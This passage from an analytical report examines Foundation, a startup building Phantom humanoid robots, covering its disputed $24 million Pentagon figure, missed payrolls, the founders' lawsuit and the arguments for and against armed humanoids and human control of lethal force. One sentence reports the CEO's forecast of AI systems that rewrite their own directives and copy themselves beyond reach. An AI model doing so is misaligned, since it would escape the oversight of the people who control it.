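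Democrats quickly criticised the award. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "corruption in plain sight", and House Democrats asked inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, to review contracting practices tied to the president's family, according to Hoodline's *Eric Trump's Robot Army* (2026). Pathak told WIRED that people don't realise Trump "actually is an engineer at heart" and does a lot of milling at home. This may defend Trump's qualifications, but it does not answer a charge of favouritism.

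Warren's charge has a factual problem, because the fresh award that she was attacking seems not to exist. WIRED asked Foundation for details and received a list of contracts that had come with Boardwalk or through IHMC. Foundation bought Boardwalk in 2024, and Focal News places IHMC's large award about a year before the broadcast. An appointment in March 2026 cannot have produced either. (Trump might have invested earlier than he became an adviser, which would complicate this.)

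The charge is stronger when applied to possible future sales. The company says it is discussing armed robots with officials who serve under the president, and the president's son stands to gain if they buy some. That is a conflict of interest regardless of the size of the earlier contracts or whether any money has changed hands.

Foundation has also pitched Phantom as a border guard. De Boer traces the company's contact with the Department of Homeland Security to LeBlanc's meeting with Kaploun. In an April interview with Fox News, quoted in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026), Pathak said he was talking to many national-security bodies, including Homeland Security, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

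Wilkins (2026) reports in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* that the department was meeting humanoid makers by August, but that any contracts were still some way off. Pathak said a pilot could begin quickly. Abdullahi notes in *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* that the department had announced no such programme, and suggests surveillance as the more realistic first step. Signatories of the 2022 letter could also bid for surveillance work.

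Israel is another possible customer. Mark (2026), in *Eric Trump-backed startup wants to send humanoid robots into Gaza's tunnels*, reports talks in November about a sale, possibly for combat roles, but says that a rumour that Israel had ordered 1,000 robots was false. The source is a blog that relies on a social-media post, so this is at most a lead that needs confirming.

### Where the $24 million came from

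Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported a $24 million Pentagon deal on 3 April, almost three weeks before Bartiromo cited the figure on air. A Foundation spokesperson gave the same figure in the reposted interview with Pathak, and Fox Business then used it in the headline *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. But reporters who looked into Foundation's government business came up with quite different totals.

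| Source | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Boer | no date | $10 million | Defence contracts, without a breakdown |
| NBC Bay Area, in eWeek | February 2026 | At least $18 million | Army, Air Force and Navy contracts in federal data |
| Semafor | April 2026 | $24 million | A single deal with the Pentagon |
| WIRED | July 2026 | No total | Two contracts from Boardwalk and three through IHMC |
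| Focal News | November 2026 | $3.22 million | Four contracts that Boardwalk holds |

Much of the confusion probably comes from how federal agencies distribute research money. An agency signs an agreement with one organisation, the prime recipient, which may then pay partners to do part of the work. Public spending records list the whole award under the prime recipient and list a partner's share separately, if at all. If IHMC wins an award and hires Boardwalk to build some of the hardware, Boardwalk's owner can truthfully say that it works on a project of that size, but it has not won the award and will receive only part of the money.

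Focal News found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, but the records do show Boardwalk's four contracts, which are worth about 13 percent of the claimed $24 million. IHMC secured an award of between $24 million and $25 million about a year before the Fox broadcast. Because the amounts match so closely, Foundation was probably quoting its partner's award as its own. The claimed figure does not look like a combined total, because IHMC's award and Boardwalk's contracts add up to more than $27 million.

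Foundation gave WIRED details of three contracts that came through IHMC. Foundation's share of those contracts, together with Boardwalk's money, could conceivably add up to $24 million, but only if nearly $21 million reached the company through IHMC. Foundation could show whether it did by publishing its subcontracts.

NBC Bay Area's figure is harder to explain, because the station also used federal contracting data but arrived at nearly six times what Focal News reports for Boardwalk. It may have counted some of IHMC's money, and it may also have counted what the contracts could eventually be worth. Federal databases list that potential value alongside what the government has committed so far, and the two can differ greatly. The value of a "contract" can mean either amount, and a start-up looking for investors has a strong incentive to quote the higher one.

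In a smaller mismatch, Foundation told WIRED about two contracts from Boardwalk, while Focal News counted four. Foundation may have listed only the contracts still running. Or Boardwalk may have won two more after the purchase, in which case WIRED was slightly too harsh in concluding that Foundation had not independently secured new government money.

Foundation does have ties to the Pentagon, since it owns a company with military contracts and works with an institute that has bigger ones. But the claim that it had "just" won $24 million appears to be wrong about both the winner and the date. In November 2026, Wilkins still wrote that Foundation had a $24 million contract in place, but traced it to the Boardwalk purchase. In 2024, Foundation had likewise claimed a very large number based on a real but modest relationship with General Motors.

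In the dispute over arming robots, the purpose of the money matters more than the amount. According to eWeek, the contracts that NBC Bay Area found were for research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. Fox Business described robots "designed to breach enemy sites", which sounds much closer to combat, but a contract to study whether a humanoid can go through a door first would not be a contract to arm one. Even if Foundation were entitled to the whole $24 million, that would not show that the Pentagon has paid for an armed humanoid.

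### Missed payrolls and a founders' quarrel

In August 2026, Foundation did not have enough cash for payroll, and employees waited about two days until an existing investor supplied a bridge loan, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). The company then missed its 30 October payroll altogether. Staff had last been paid on 15 October.

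Employees then lost their health insurance. *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Foundation told staff in a Friday evening memo that their cover had ended as of October. Some may therefore have seen a doctor while believing they were insured. Foundation offered temporary cover for November and promised to reimburse the premiums. It blamed Rippling, its benefits administrator. Rippling disputed this and pointed to what happens when clients cannot meet their payroll and benefits obligations.

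CNBC reported on 14 November that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company, which people familiar with the matter said went towards a home. The loan was almost certainly made in 2025. CNBC's December report gives that year, and court documents in LeBlanc's lawsuit, as described by Focal News, give August 2025, although Economy Media's summary of the November report says 2024. Pathak was the only board member at the time and authorised the loan to himself. By Sacra's figures, it equalled more than a fifth of what Foundation had raised by early 2025.

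Pathak told staff that the loan had nothing to do with the cash shortage, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by CNBC and Business Insider. He also said he had put his own money into Foundation and drew only a nominal salary. Both statements could be true, but $4.6 million would presumably have covered at least some of the missed wages.

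LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the shortage and asked the company's lawyer for the paperwork. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November. The termination letter accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" without naming an incident, according to Business Insider's account of the complaint. LeBlanc denies the accusation. He sued the company and Pathak in Los Angeles on 2 December, alleging wrongful termination, retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. He calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" who hid the loan from investors.

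Both sides agree that Pathak fired LeBlanc, but they disagree about why, and no court has ruled on the dispute. LeBlanc has a financial interest in his version, because he says the dismissal put his shares at risk. He is also not a neutral witness to the company's earlier claims, because he spent two years helping to sell it.

Other people had said that Foundation owed them money before the founders fell out in public. Brandon Shrewsbury, the chief robotics engineer, lost his job in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options would have vested. In July 2026 he went to court to seek arbitration over $100,000 in severance and expenses. Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, sued in August for $1.25 million. LeBlanc says Foundation owes vendors and other creditors a total of about $7 million, more than twice the value of Boardwalk's four contracts.

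Baro's case also gives an idea of Foundation's actual scale. In 2025, Foundation ordered $2.2 million in components from the firm as part of a plan to build 100 robots. That December, Assembly Magazine reported plans for 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. By the time of LeBlanc's lawsuit, the founders' target for 2027 had fallen to 5,000.

On 30 November Foundation dismissed the four Los Angeles employees who had reported to LeBlanc, and Pathak said their work was moving to San Francisco. Sethi has also left, according to Faisal, although Tribe Capital remains one of the lead investors. That leaves Pathak as the only one of the three founders still at the company. He is chief executive and the only board member, and he owns most of the shares. Eric Trump is still an investor and adviser.

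In early 2025, Pathak told Sacra that too much capital kills young companies, and that he would be prouder of spending less than $100 million than of raising $2 billion. By the spring of 2026, he was seeking $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion, according to The Next Web. He had not closed a round by early December. Foundation had recently paid one month of back wages but missed November's payroll for most workers. Pathak was seeking another bridge loan, along with $150 million from Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate with ties to the Trump family.

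He is the only member of the board, so no other director can stop him from arming Phantom if he finds the money. For now, a shortage of cash limits him more than any pledge does.

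## Foundation's case for arming humanoid robots

Pathak and LeBlanc made the case for armed humanoids in interviews between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, before they fell out. Pathak's fullest statement is in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, the transcript of an interview from Thanksgiving Day 2025. Software produced the transcript, so a few words may be wrong. LeBlanc's fullest statement is in Campbell's *March of the Machines* (2026), a feature in Time. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a cover story in Uganda's *The Independent*, reprints the feature with some additions.

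Foundation argues roughly that some jobs in war kill the soldiers who do them, and that a machine could do those jobs instead. Some of the jobs involve shooting, so the machine needs a gun, and it should have a human shape because buildings, vehicles and guns are made for human bodies. Foundation also argues that such a machine would spare civilians whom an air strike would kill, and that an army with enough of them might never have to use them. In its view, China and Russia will build them anyway, so an American company that refuses only weakens its own side.

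### The first body through the door

LeBlanc, who went on more than 300 combat missions as a Marine, told Time there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". A robot cannot come home traumatised or commit a war crime out of stress, and it can keep working amid radiation or chemical agents.

Pathak makes the same argument about entering buildings. Whoever goes in first doesn't know who is inside and has to come through a door that the people inside already know about. If a robot goes first and someone shoots it, the army loses a machine but learns where the gunman is.

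The military jobs Pathak listed don't require the robot to have a gun. Koetsier remarked that most of them involved moving, checking and building things. Pathak replied that robots would probably pull the trigger "at some point", because enemies will not expose themselves to a "docile" robot. He said the robot therefore has to be "first body in and deadly".

This is his clearest explanation of why a robot that takes a soldier's risks must also be able to kill. A gunman behind a sofa can let an unarmed robot walk past and wait for the soldiers. If the robot might shoot him, he has to fire, run or give up. The argument holds only if the robot can find him, tell him apart from a frightened resident behind the same sofa, and shoot accurately, and if the army has no easier way of finding him, such as a small drone with a camera.

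A roboticist who knows Foundation gave WIRED the strongest outside support for sending robots in first. The roboticist said the idea makes sense with "a military hat" on, because the first entry through a door is "where soldiers still die". The example was Fallujah, where several thousand insurgents hid among 10,000 buildings and American troops went from door to door. The roboticist placed this in the first Gulf War, but the house-to-house fighting was in 2004, during the Iraq War. The roboticist is also surprised that nobody has fielded such robots yet.

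The Fallujah example shows why an army would want a robot at the door. It is weaker support for arming the robot, and the quoted remarks do not mention a gun. The roboticist also asked for anonymity to protect business relationships, so readers cannot tell whether those relationships include a stake in Foundation's success.

Ground robots already take some of these risks in Ukraine. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that when the enemy destroys a remotely operated robot, its operator survives. Some of the robots carry weapons. In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers came out of a wrecked building and surrendered to one, according to The Independent. LeBlanc returned from Ukraine describing "a complete robot war" in which humans merely support the machines. RAND is more cautious and expects robots, for now, to support the fight rather than lead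 it. The robot that took the prisoners was an uncrewed ground vehicle, so the episode supports arming robots in general but not humanoids in particular.

### Sparing the rest of the building

Pathak also argues that armed humanoids would save civilians. He told Koetsier that if an army is targeting one person in a building and does not want to risk its soldiers, it can only "take down the entire building". He argues that a humanoid could go in after that person.

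Pathak overstates how few choices armies have. The Independent describes Ukrainian drones that fly through windows to kill particular people, which is much more precise than demolition. His comparison is strongest for places a drone cannot easily search, such as a basement behind a closed door.

Even in that case, the robot saves civilians only if the commander would otherwise have bombed the building. If the commander would have waited or called off the mission, sending in a robot adds a gunfight without preventing a bombing. The robot must also tell the target from everyone else at home, probably in poor light and under fire.

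American officials have supported the general idea. At United Nations talks in 2026, they said AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate", according to Duncan. But they were defending military AI as a whole and did not mention humanoids in those remarks.

One of Foundation's plans fits badly with the argument that armed robots would spare civilians. Semafor reported in April 2026 that the company intended to move into front-line deployments "where civilians are out of reach". That is a sensible place for an unproven machine, but using robots there would not reduce harm to civilians.

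### Using what the army already has

LeBlanc argues that the robot should look like a person because the American military already owns huge numbers of heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees, all of which need human hands. A robot with hands could use them as they are, so a humanoid "unlocks the entire U.S. military", he told Time. Pathak makes the same point about everything from screwdrivers to weapons in the BBC report that Hiru News reprinted.

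Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Foundation's case some independent support in The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. She notes that the stairwells, ladders and basements of modern cities were built for people to move through, so a humanoid could have advantages there over tracked or four-legged robots. LeBlanc adds that robots could carry supplies into low bunkers that drones cannot reach.

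This part of the case holds only if a humanoid is cheaper or more useful than automating the equipment directly. Scout AI, another Californian start-up, is putting its software into existing tanks, utility vehicles and drones. An army can make a Humvee drive itself without putting a robot in the driver's seat. LeBlanc's argument is stronger for rifles and staircases, where the alternative to a robot with hands and legs is a special machine for each job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution doubts the argument even there. She told CNBC that Ukraine has shown the need to build quickly and cheaply, and a humanoid is complex and expensive.

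### Enough robots to prevent a war

Pathak told Koetsier that if the American military had 100,000 robots and could show that they worked, it would "end a lot of wars before they start". He believes in peace through strength, the idea that nobody attacks a country they expect to lose to. He compares robots to nuclear weapons, and LeBlanc likewise thinks giant robot armies would cancel each other out.

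However, peace through strength works best if America is ahead, while mutual deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, requires both sides to be well armed. Pathak has said he wants both. He told Time that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it speeds up innovation, and added, "We want China to have humanoid robots." By the end of May he wanted to give the American military robots "better than anything China has", according to The Next Web.

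LeBlanc's vision of future war weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. He looks forward to "droid battles", in which humanoids walk towards each other beneath a crowd of drones and war becomes "an economic conflict". Nuclear weapons deter because leaders fear losing their cities. A government that expects to lose only hardware has less reason to avoid a fight, unless it believes its people will be next once the hardware is gone. Collin Otis, a co-founder of Scout AI, told Time that a nation would surrender once it had lost the battle of machines, because sending people against the machines would be "so catastrophic".

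Foundation is also far from the scale and price it projects. At the current price of about $100,000, 100,000 Phantoms would cost the Pentagon $10 billion. Pathak expects the cost per robot to fall below $20,000, but only after Foundation has built half a million. The company had deployed about ten by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026).

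The argument for deterrence by numbers is also in tension with the argument from precision. According to Politis's summary of his Euronews interview, Pathak said that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision. But he has also described swarms of thousands and a ground force of hundreds of thousands. A single robot doing precise work in a stairwell is a very different product from a mass army, and evidence that one works would not show much about the other.

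### Why refusing only "sounds virtuous"

These arguments help explain Pathak's charge. If armed robots would save soldiers and bystanders, a company that refuses to build them keeps its conscience clear while other people die. In the BBC report, he also calls it dangerous that more firms are not following Foundation.

Pathak also makes this argument through Isaac Asimov, whose *Foundation* novels gave the company its name. Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, by failing to act, to let a human come to harm. Duncan reports that Pathak concentrates on the second half. But the first half still applies, so a robot that shot an attacker to save a child would break Asimov's law. Most people would probably forgive the robot, and the laws of war permit soldiers to shoot in such a case. Pathak's argument depends on the more ordinary principle that killing in defence of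 others is allowed, which Asimov's law does not include.

Pathak also points to rivals, saying that an arms race in humanoid soldiers is "already happening" and that China is not having the debate Americans are having. "Courage comes in limited supply," he said in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. "If you build a utopia, you have to be able to defend it."

Rivalry with China and Russia justifies arming Phantom only if three conditions hold. Those countries would have to arm humanoids no matter what American companies do, the humanoids would have to work well enough to put an army without them at a disadvantage, and drones or ground vehicles would have to be unable to make up for that disadvantage. The last condition depends on the advantages of the human shape, so a reader who thinks tracked robots are the better weapon can accept everything Pathak says about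 China and still see no need for an armed humanoid.

Pathak also overstates what the 2022 letter's signatories refused to do when he accuses people of "pretending that you don't need to weaponize robots". They only ruled out arming one kind of robot. To prove that their refusal leads to deaths, he would have to show that armed humanoids could save people whom other weapons could not.

### His answer to the killer-robot films

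When interviewers bring up *The Terminator*, as they regularly do, Pathak argues that humanoids would be an inefficient way to cause mass destruction. He told Euronews that a bomb would be cheaper than a group of humanoids for anyone with that aim. He also argues that an AI bent on destroying humanity would choose drones or nuclear weapons. He worries more about what he calls "AI terrorism", in which people use widely available models to carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation or arm consumer drones. He thinks AI systems that can rewrite their own directives and copy themselves out of reach are "three, four, maybe five hops away".

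This reply answers the films fairly well, since a humanoid that walks at human speed and needs charging is poorly suited to ending the world. But the letter's signatories were worried about someone using a robot to threaten or hurt particular people, which the reply does not address. It may even weaken Pathak's case. If a humanoid can enter a building and kill one person while leaving the rest unharmed, it would be as useful to an assassin as to an army.

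### What Phantom does now, and when it might fire

Foundation's claims about what its robots can do now are much more modest than its arguments for arming them. Semafor reported that the robots can inspect and transport weapons, and the research contracts that The Next Web describes cover feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. When Time visited in February 2026, a Phantom posed with a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle, which doesn't show that it can aim them. Phantoms also fell over more than once during the visit.

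The founders described breaching, or forcing a way into a building, as the next step. Pathak told Koetsier in November 2025 that Foundation was already "in the process of" its first breaching pilot. In March 2026, Time reported that tests with a Marine Corps course, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors, had yet to begin. If this is the same pilot, it was less advanced than Pathak had suggested, and it involved blowing open doors rather than shooting anyone.

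For firing weapons and fighting at the front, Pathak has given several dates.

| When he spoke | Source | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Koetsier | Robots pull the trigger "at some point" |
| Late 2025 | NewsNation | Robots enter active battlefields before soldiers within ten years |
| Spring 2026 | *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* | Complex missions, such as extracting a target, in five to ten years |
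| May 2026 | The Next Web | American front lines within 12 to 18 months |
| July 2026 | WIRED | An announcement about "kinetic things", meaning weapons, within a couple of months |
| July 2026 | Politis | Tests of weapon options "as early as next year" |

Even the May forecast is uncertain. Komersant Ukrainian's *Humanoid robots in the war against Russia* draws on the same CNBC interview but reports that Foundation will begin "advanced testing" with the American military over the next 18 months, a much smaller promise than deployment at the front.

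Pathak has also changed his account of the Ukrainian trial. In the spring he said it only involved picking up supplies. That conflicts with his June claim about weaponisation there, unless the testing expanded in between. His position on human control has changed too. In 2025 he said Phantom would be autonomous "on how, but not on what", with people deciding where it shoots, but in 2026 he began to allow exceptions.

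The timelines for deployment and weapons may still be compatible. Deployment twelve to eighteen months after the end of May 2026 would fall between late May and late November 2027, and weapons testing might begin that year if Foundation can pay its engineers. On that schedule, the first Phantoms at an American front line would probably be unarmed and carrying supplies, which the 2022 letter allows.

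## The case for keeping the decision to kill with people

Stop Killer Robots, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and roboticists such as Clearpath's Ryan Gariepy want a person to make every decision to kill, whatever kind of machine carries it out. Pope Leo XIV has also spoken out against autonomous weapons, according to Duncan.

Supporters of human control are mostly worried about states, unlike the signatories of the 2022 letter, who accept the weapons that states already use. They don't all want the same amount of control. Gariepy's 2014 letter in effect asked for human sign-off. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement from 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to preserve "meaningful human control", a looser standard. An officer who approves an attack on one building for the next ten minutes, watches it and can call it off might have meaningful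 control without approving each shot.

### Who answers for a death

Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that autonomous weapons blur accountability, according to Humanoid.guide. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When someone dies wrongfully in a war, some person should have to answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything, and punishing it would be pointless.
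3. If the machine chose the victim, then the commander, the operator and the engineers can each truthfully say that they did not choose that victim and could not have foreseen the choice.
4. So nobody answers for some wrongful deaths.
5. Armies should not use weapons that have this result.

Michael Horowitz, the former defence official, rejects the third premise because he thinks responsibility moves back to the commander who decided to use force.

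Suppose a commander sends an armed humanoid into an apartment block with orders to shoot anyone holding a rifle, and it shoots a plumber holding a pipe. If tests had shown that the robot confuses pipes with rifles, the commander is to blame for sending it, and Horowitz is plainly right. If the robot had told them apart ten thousand times in a row, the commander looks unlucky rather than guilty. The army can still record the commander as responsible, but punishing someone for an error they could not have foreseen seems unfair.

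However, a soldier can also shoot a plumber after mistaking his pipe for a rifle. If the mistake was honest and reasonable, the soldier may face no punishment either, and few people conclude from this that armies should stop using soldiers. But the soldier can tell an investigator what he saw. For a robot, the investigator would need a record of what its cameras picked up and why its software classed the pipe as a rifle. An army could require such records, and a government could make a named officer liable for whatever the machine does.

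The responsibility argument therefore seems to support strict rules on records and liability more than a ban. It would support a ban if armies could not be trusted to investigate themselves, which is a plausible worry. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI leaves accountability with the chain of command rather than outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

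### The dignity of the person killed

Van Rooijen also says that autonomous weapons dehumanise conflict, and Guterres's moral objection seems to rest on a similar idea. Neither of them sets out the reasoning in full, but it probably needs these steps:

1. Every person has a worth that anyone about to kill them must take into account, even if they are an enemy soldier and a lawful target.
2. Only someone who understands what it means to kill a person can do this.
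3. A targeting program does not understand it. The program compares sensor data with a description of a target.
4. So when a program chooses whom to kill, nobody has taken that person's worth into account.
5. This wrongs the victim, even if a soldier in the same place would also have fired.

If the last step is right, even a robot that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed.

If dignity requires an individual decision about each person killed, much ordinary warfare violates it. Gunners who shell a wood at night, for example, do not consider each person in it. A defender of the argument could reply that a person at least decided to shell the wood, knowing there were people there, but a commander who sends a robot into an apartment block has made the same kind of decision.

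Perhaps the difference is that a shell kills whoever is there, while the robot selects one of two men on a landing and shoots him without any human having made that choice. This difference is real, though it is hard to say how much it should matter to the man who is shot.

An American official gave a blunter reply at the UN talks in 2026, saying, according to Duncan, that "human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed" even when they comply with the law. Soldiers kill out of panic or revenge, and a frightened nineteen-year-old who shoots a prisoner has not considered the prisoner's worth either. If robots made fewer such mistakes, the people living in the building might well prefer the robots.

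The official was arguing against an international standard that might slow innovation, and people's flaws do not show that machines are better. But in response, supporters of the dignity argument do have to choose whether they would keep the decision human even if a robot turned out to kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Keeping it human would then mean accepting extra deaths. Anyone who would drop the rule in that case was worried about accuracy rather than dignity.

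### Machines that fail in unexpected ways

Gariepy worries about accuracy, objecting that the technology fails unpredictably. Soldiers fail too, but mostly in ways that armies know about. They get tired, frightened and angry, and a sergeant can see it happening. Software can pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody thought to test. If five hundred robots run the same software, they may all make the same mistake, such as taking a pipe for a rifle.

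The Pentagon accepts much of this argument. The 2012 version of its policy on autonomous weapons lists malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes that could lead such weapons to attack the wrong target, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at IHMC, Foundation's research partner, told the BBC that autonomous systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". He added that human soldiers can defeat AI by doing unusual things.

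Van Rooijen also has a worry that applies only to humanoids. As unarmed ones become familiar in civilian life, people may stop seeing humanoids as dangerous. Someone used to a humanoid bringing parcels might walk straight up to an armed one in the street, which could shoot them if it treats a fast approach as a threat.

Requiring human approval would help with some of these failures. An officer who sees a pipe can refuse to approve the shot. But the officer sees only what the robot sends, and if the software has already drawn a red box around the pipe and labelled it a rifle, the officer may well agree. The risk grows when officers have to decide quickly, and the American military has boasted that AI tools greatly increased the pace of its strikes in Iran. The House of Representatives' defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise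 influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Human approval also depends on a working radio link. If the enemy jams it, a robot that needs approval cannot fire, so armies have a practical reason to want robots that can fire without approval.

Since the technology may improve, Gariepy's objection is a weaker reason for a treaty that would still be in force in 2060.

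### What the Pentagon requires and what Foundation promised

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including weapons that people operate remotely, so it would probably apply to an armed Phantom even with a soldier at the controls.

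The directive's central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't clearly define the phrase. An operator who approves each shot might meet the requirement, but so might a commander who studies a building, judges that only enemy soldiers are inside and sends in a robot to attack them.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is less strict than many people believe. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy. Anyone in the department who wants to develop one must put it through a demanding review by senior officials or show that it qualifies for an exemption.

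CSIS was describing the 2012 version, but the 2023 revision kept the same basic approach. Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, that show the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. An operator who can switch a robot off has a veto, which is weaker than sign-off because the robot can fire if the operator looks away for a moment. A robot that needs sign-off would wait.

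Outsiders also have little chance of checking how the review works. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). If the department reviewed an armed Phantom, the public might never hear about it.

This matters for Foundation's promise, made in late 2025, that people would make the final decision on whether to fire. In March 2026 the company said it would follow Pentagon rules, which Defense Mirror described as "requiring human authorization before automated systems can engage targets" (*American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*, 2026).

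That sounds like a promise that a person would approve every attack, but the directive contains no such general rule. If Foundation meant that, it was promising more than the Pentagon requires. If it meant only that it would obey the directive, Phantom could pick its own targets once senior officials approved the system, and the promise would weaken whenever the Pentagon relaxed its policy. The directive also applies only to the American military, so it would not restrain Ukraine's army if Foundation sold it an armed robot.

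By July, Pathak wanted exceptions for urgent cases. It is now hard for him to say that a person will always make the final decision, though he can still say that Foundation will follow Pentagon rules.

### A robot with forty seconds

To see what Pathak's exception would mean in practice, suppose a Phantom stands at the top of a stairwell while medics treat two wounded soldiers in the room behind it. A man runs up from the ground floor with something long in his hand, and he will reach the door in forty seconds.

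If the robot's maker had signed the 2022 letter and kept to it, the robot would have no gun. It could shout a warning, shut the door and block it with its body, but that may not be enough if the man has a rifle.

Under a rule requiring human sign-off, an armed Phantom would send the picture to an operator. Forty seconds is plenty of time for someone who is already watching, and soldiers often have to decide in much less. But it is not enough if the operator is looking after twenty robots or the enemy has jammed the link, and Phantom must then hold its fire. The rule saves the man's life if he is a neighbour bringing a crutch, but the medics may die if he is an attacker.

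Under the current directive, the commander could have sent Phantom up the stairs with authority to fire on its own, if the system had passed its review and the mission was lawful. An operator might have had time to stop it, but nobody would have needed to approve the shot. Horowitz would say that the commander was responsible for whatever happened.

Pathak would presumably let Phantom fire, since his exception covers cases where acting could save lives. But someone has to determine that this is such a case. If the robot determines it, it must first identify the man as an attacker, and Gariepy objects that nobody should trust it to do that. If a commander determines it in advance, by telling the robot to shoot anyone who comes up the stairs with a weapon, Pathak's position is close to Horowitz's, and the robot still has to recognise a weapon.

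A robot also has less reason to hurry than a soldier. A soldier alone in the stairwell may fire early because waiting could kill him. If someone shoots Phantom, the army loses only a machine, so a Phantom on its own can wait until the man raises a rifle, or even until he fires. The case for letting it fire without human sign-off is much stronger when there are medics behind the door, because waiting could get them killed.

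Horowitz points out that automated defences, such as the anti-missile gun on American warships, already work this way. But that gun is meant to shoot down missiles, so it doesn't have to tell an attacker from a neighbour with a crutch. It could still endanger people by mistaking an aircraft for a missile. Even so, it is a much better precedent for letting machines shoot at objects than at people.

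### Rewriting the American rules

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review to keep up with AI. The directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing and leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force. Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum and that it made sense for the policy to adapt as the technology changed.

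Both reactions were to the order, but the details of the new directive matter more. Even the basic terms are disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It has moved faster on organising its drones and robots. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

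Congress could settle some of this by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would put the directive's review process and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to that effect, although Liang traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

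The committee's version is more specific than the directive about what these phrases mean in practice:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

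The records would partly answer the responsibility argument, since an investigator could find out why the robot shot the plumber. The tests address Gariepy's worry, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. Nothing in the list answers the dignity argument, because a robot could meet every requirement and still choose whom to kill without anyone's approval. The bill would entirely prohibit machines from making only one decision, to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

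Under the House bill, the Pentagon would consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would have more discretion. The House had passed the bill by 29 July, when Ioanes (2026) reported on another part of it in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

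There is no clear sign that Congress had enacted the Senate's language by early December. Work on a related matter, a command for robots and autonomous systems, seems to have been unfinished. The Senate committee had proposed such a command, and the 30 November memo still included plans in case Congress did not pass legislation for the one it described.

### The talks in Geneva

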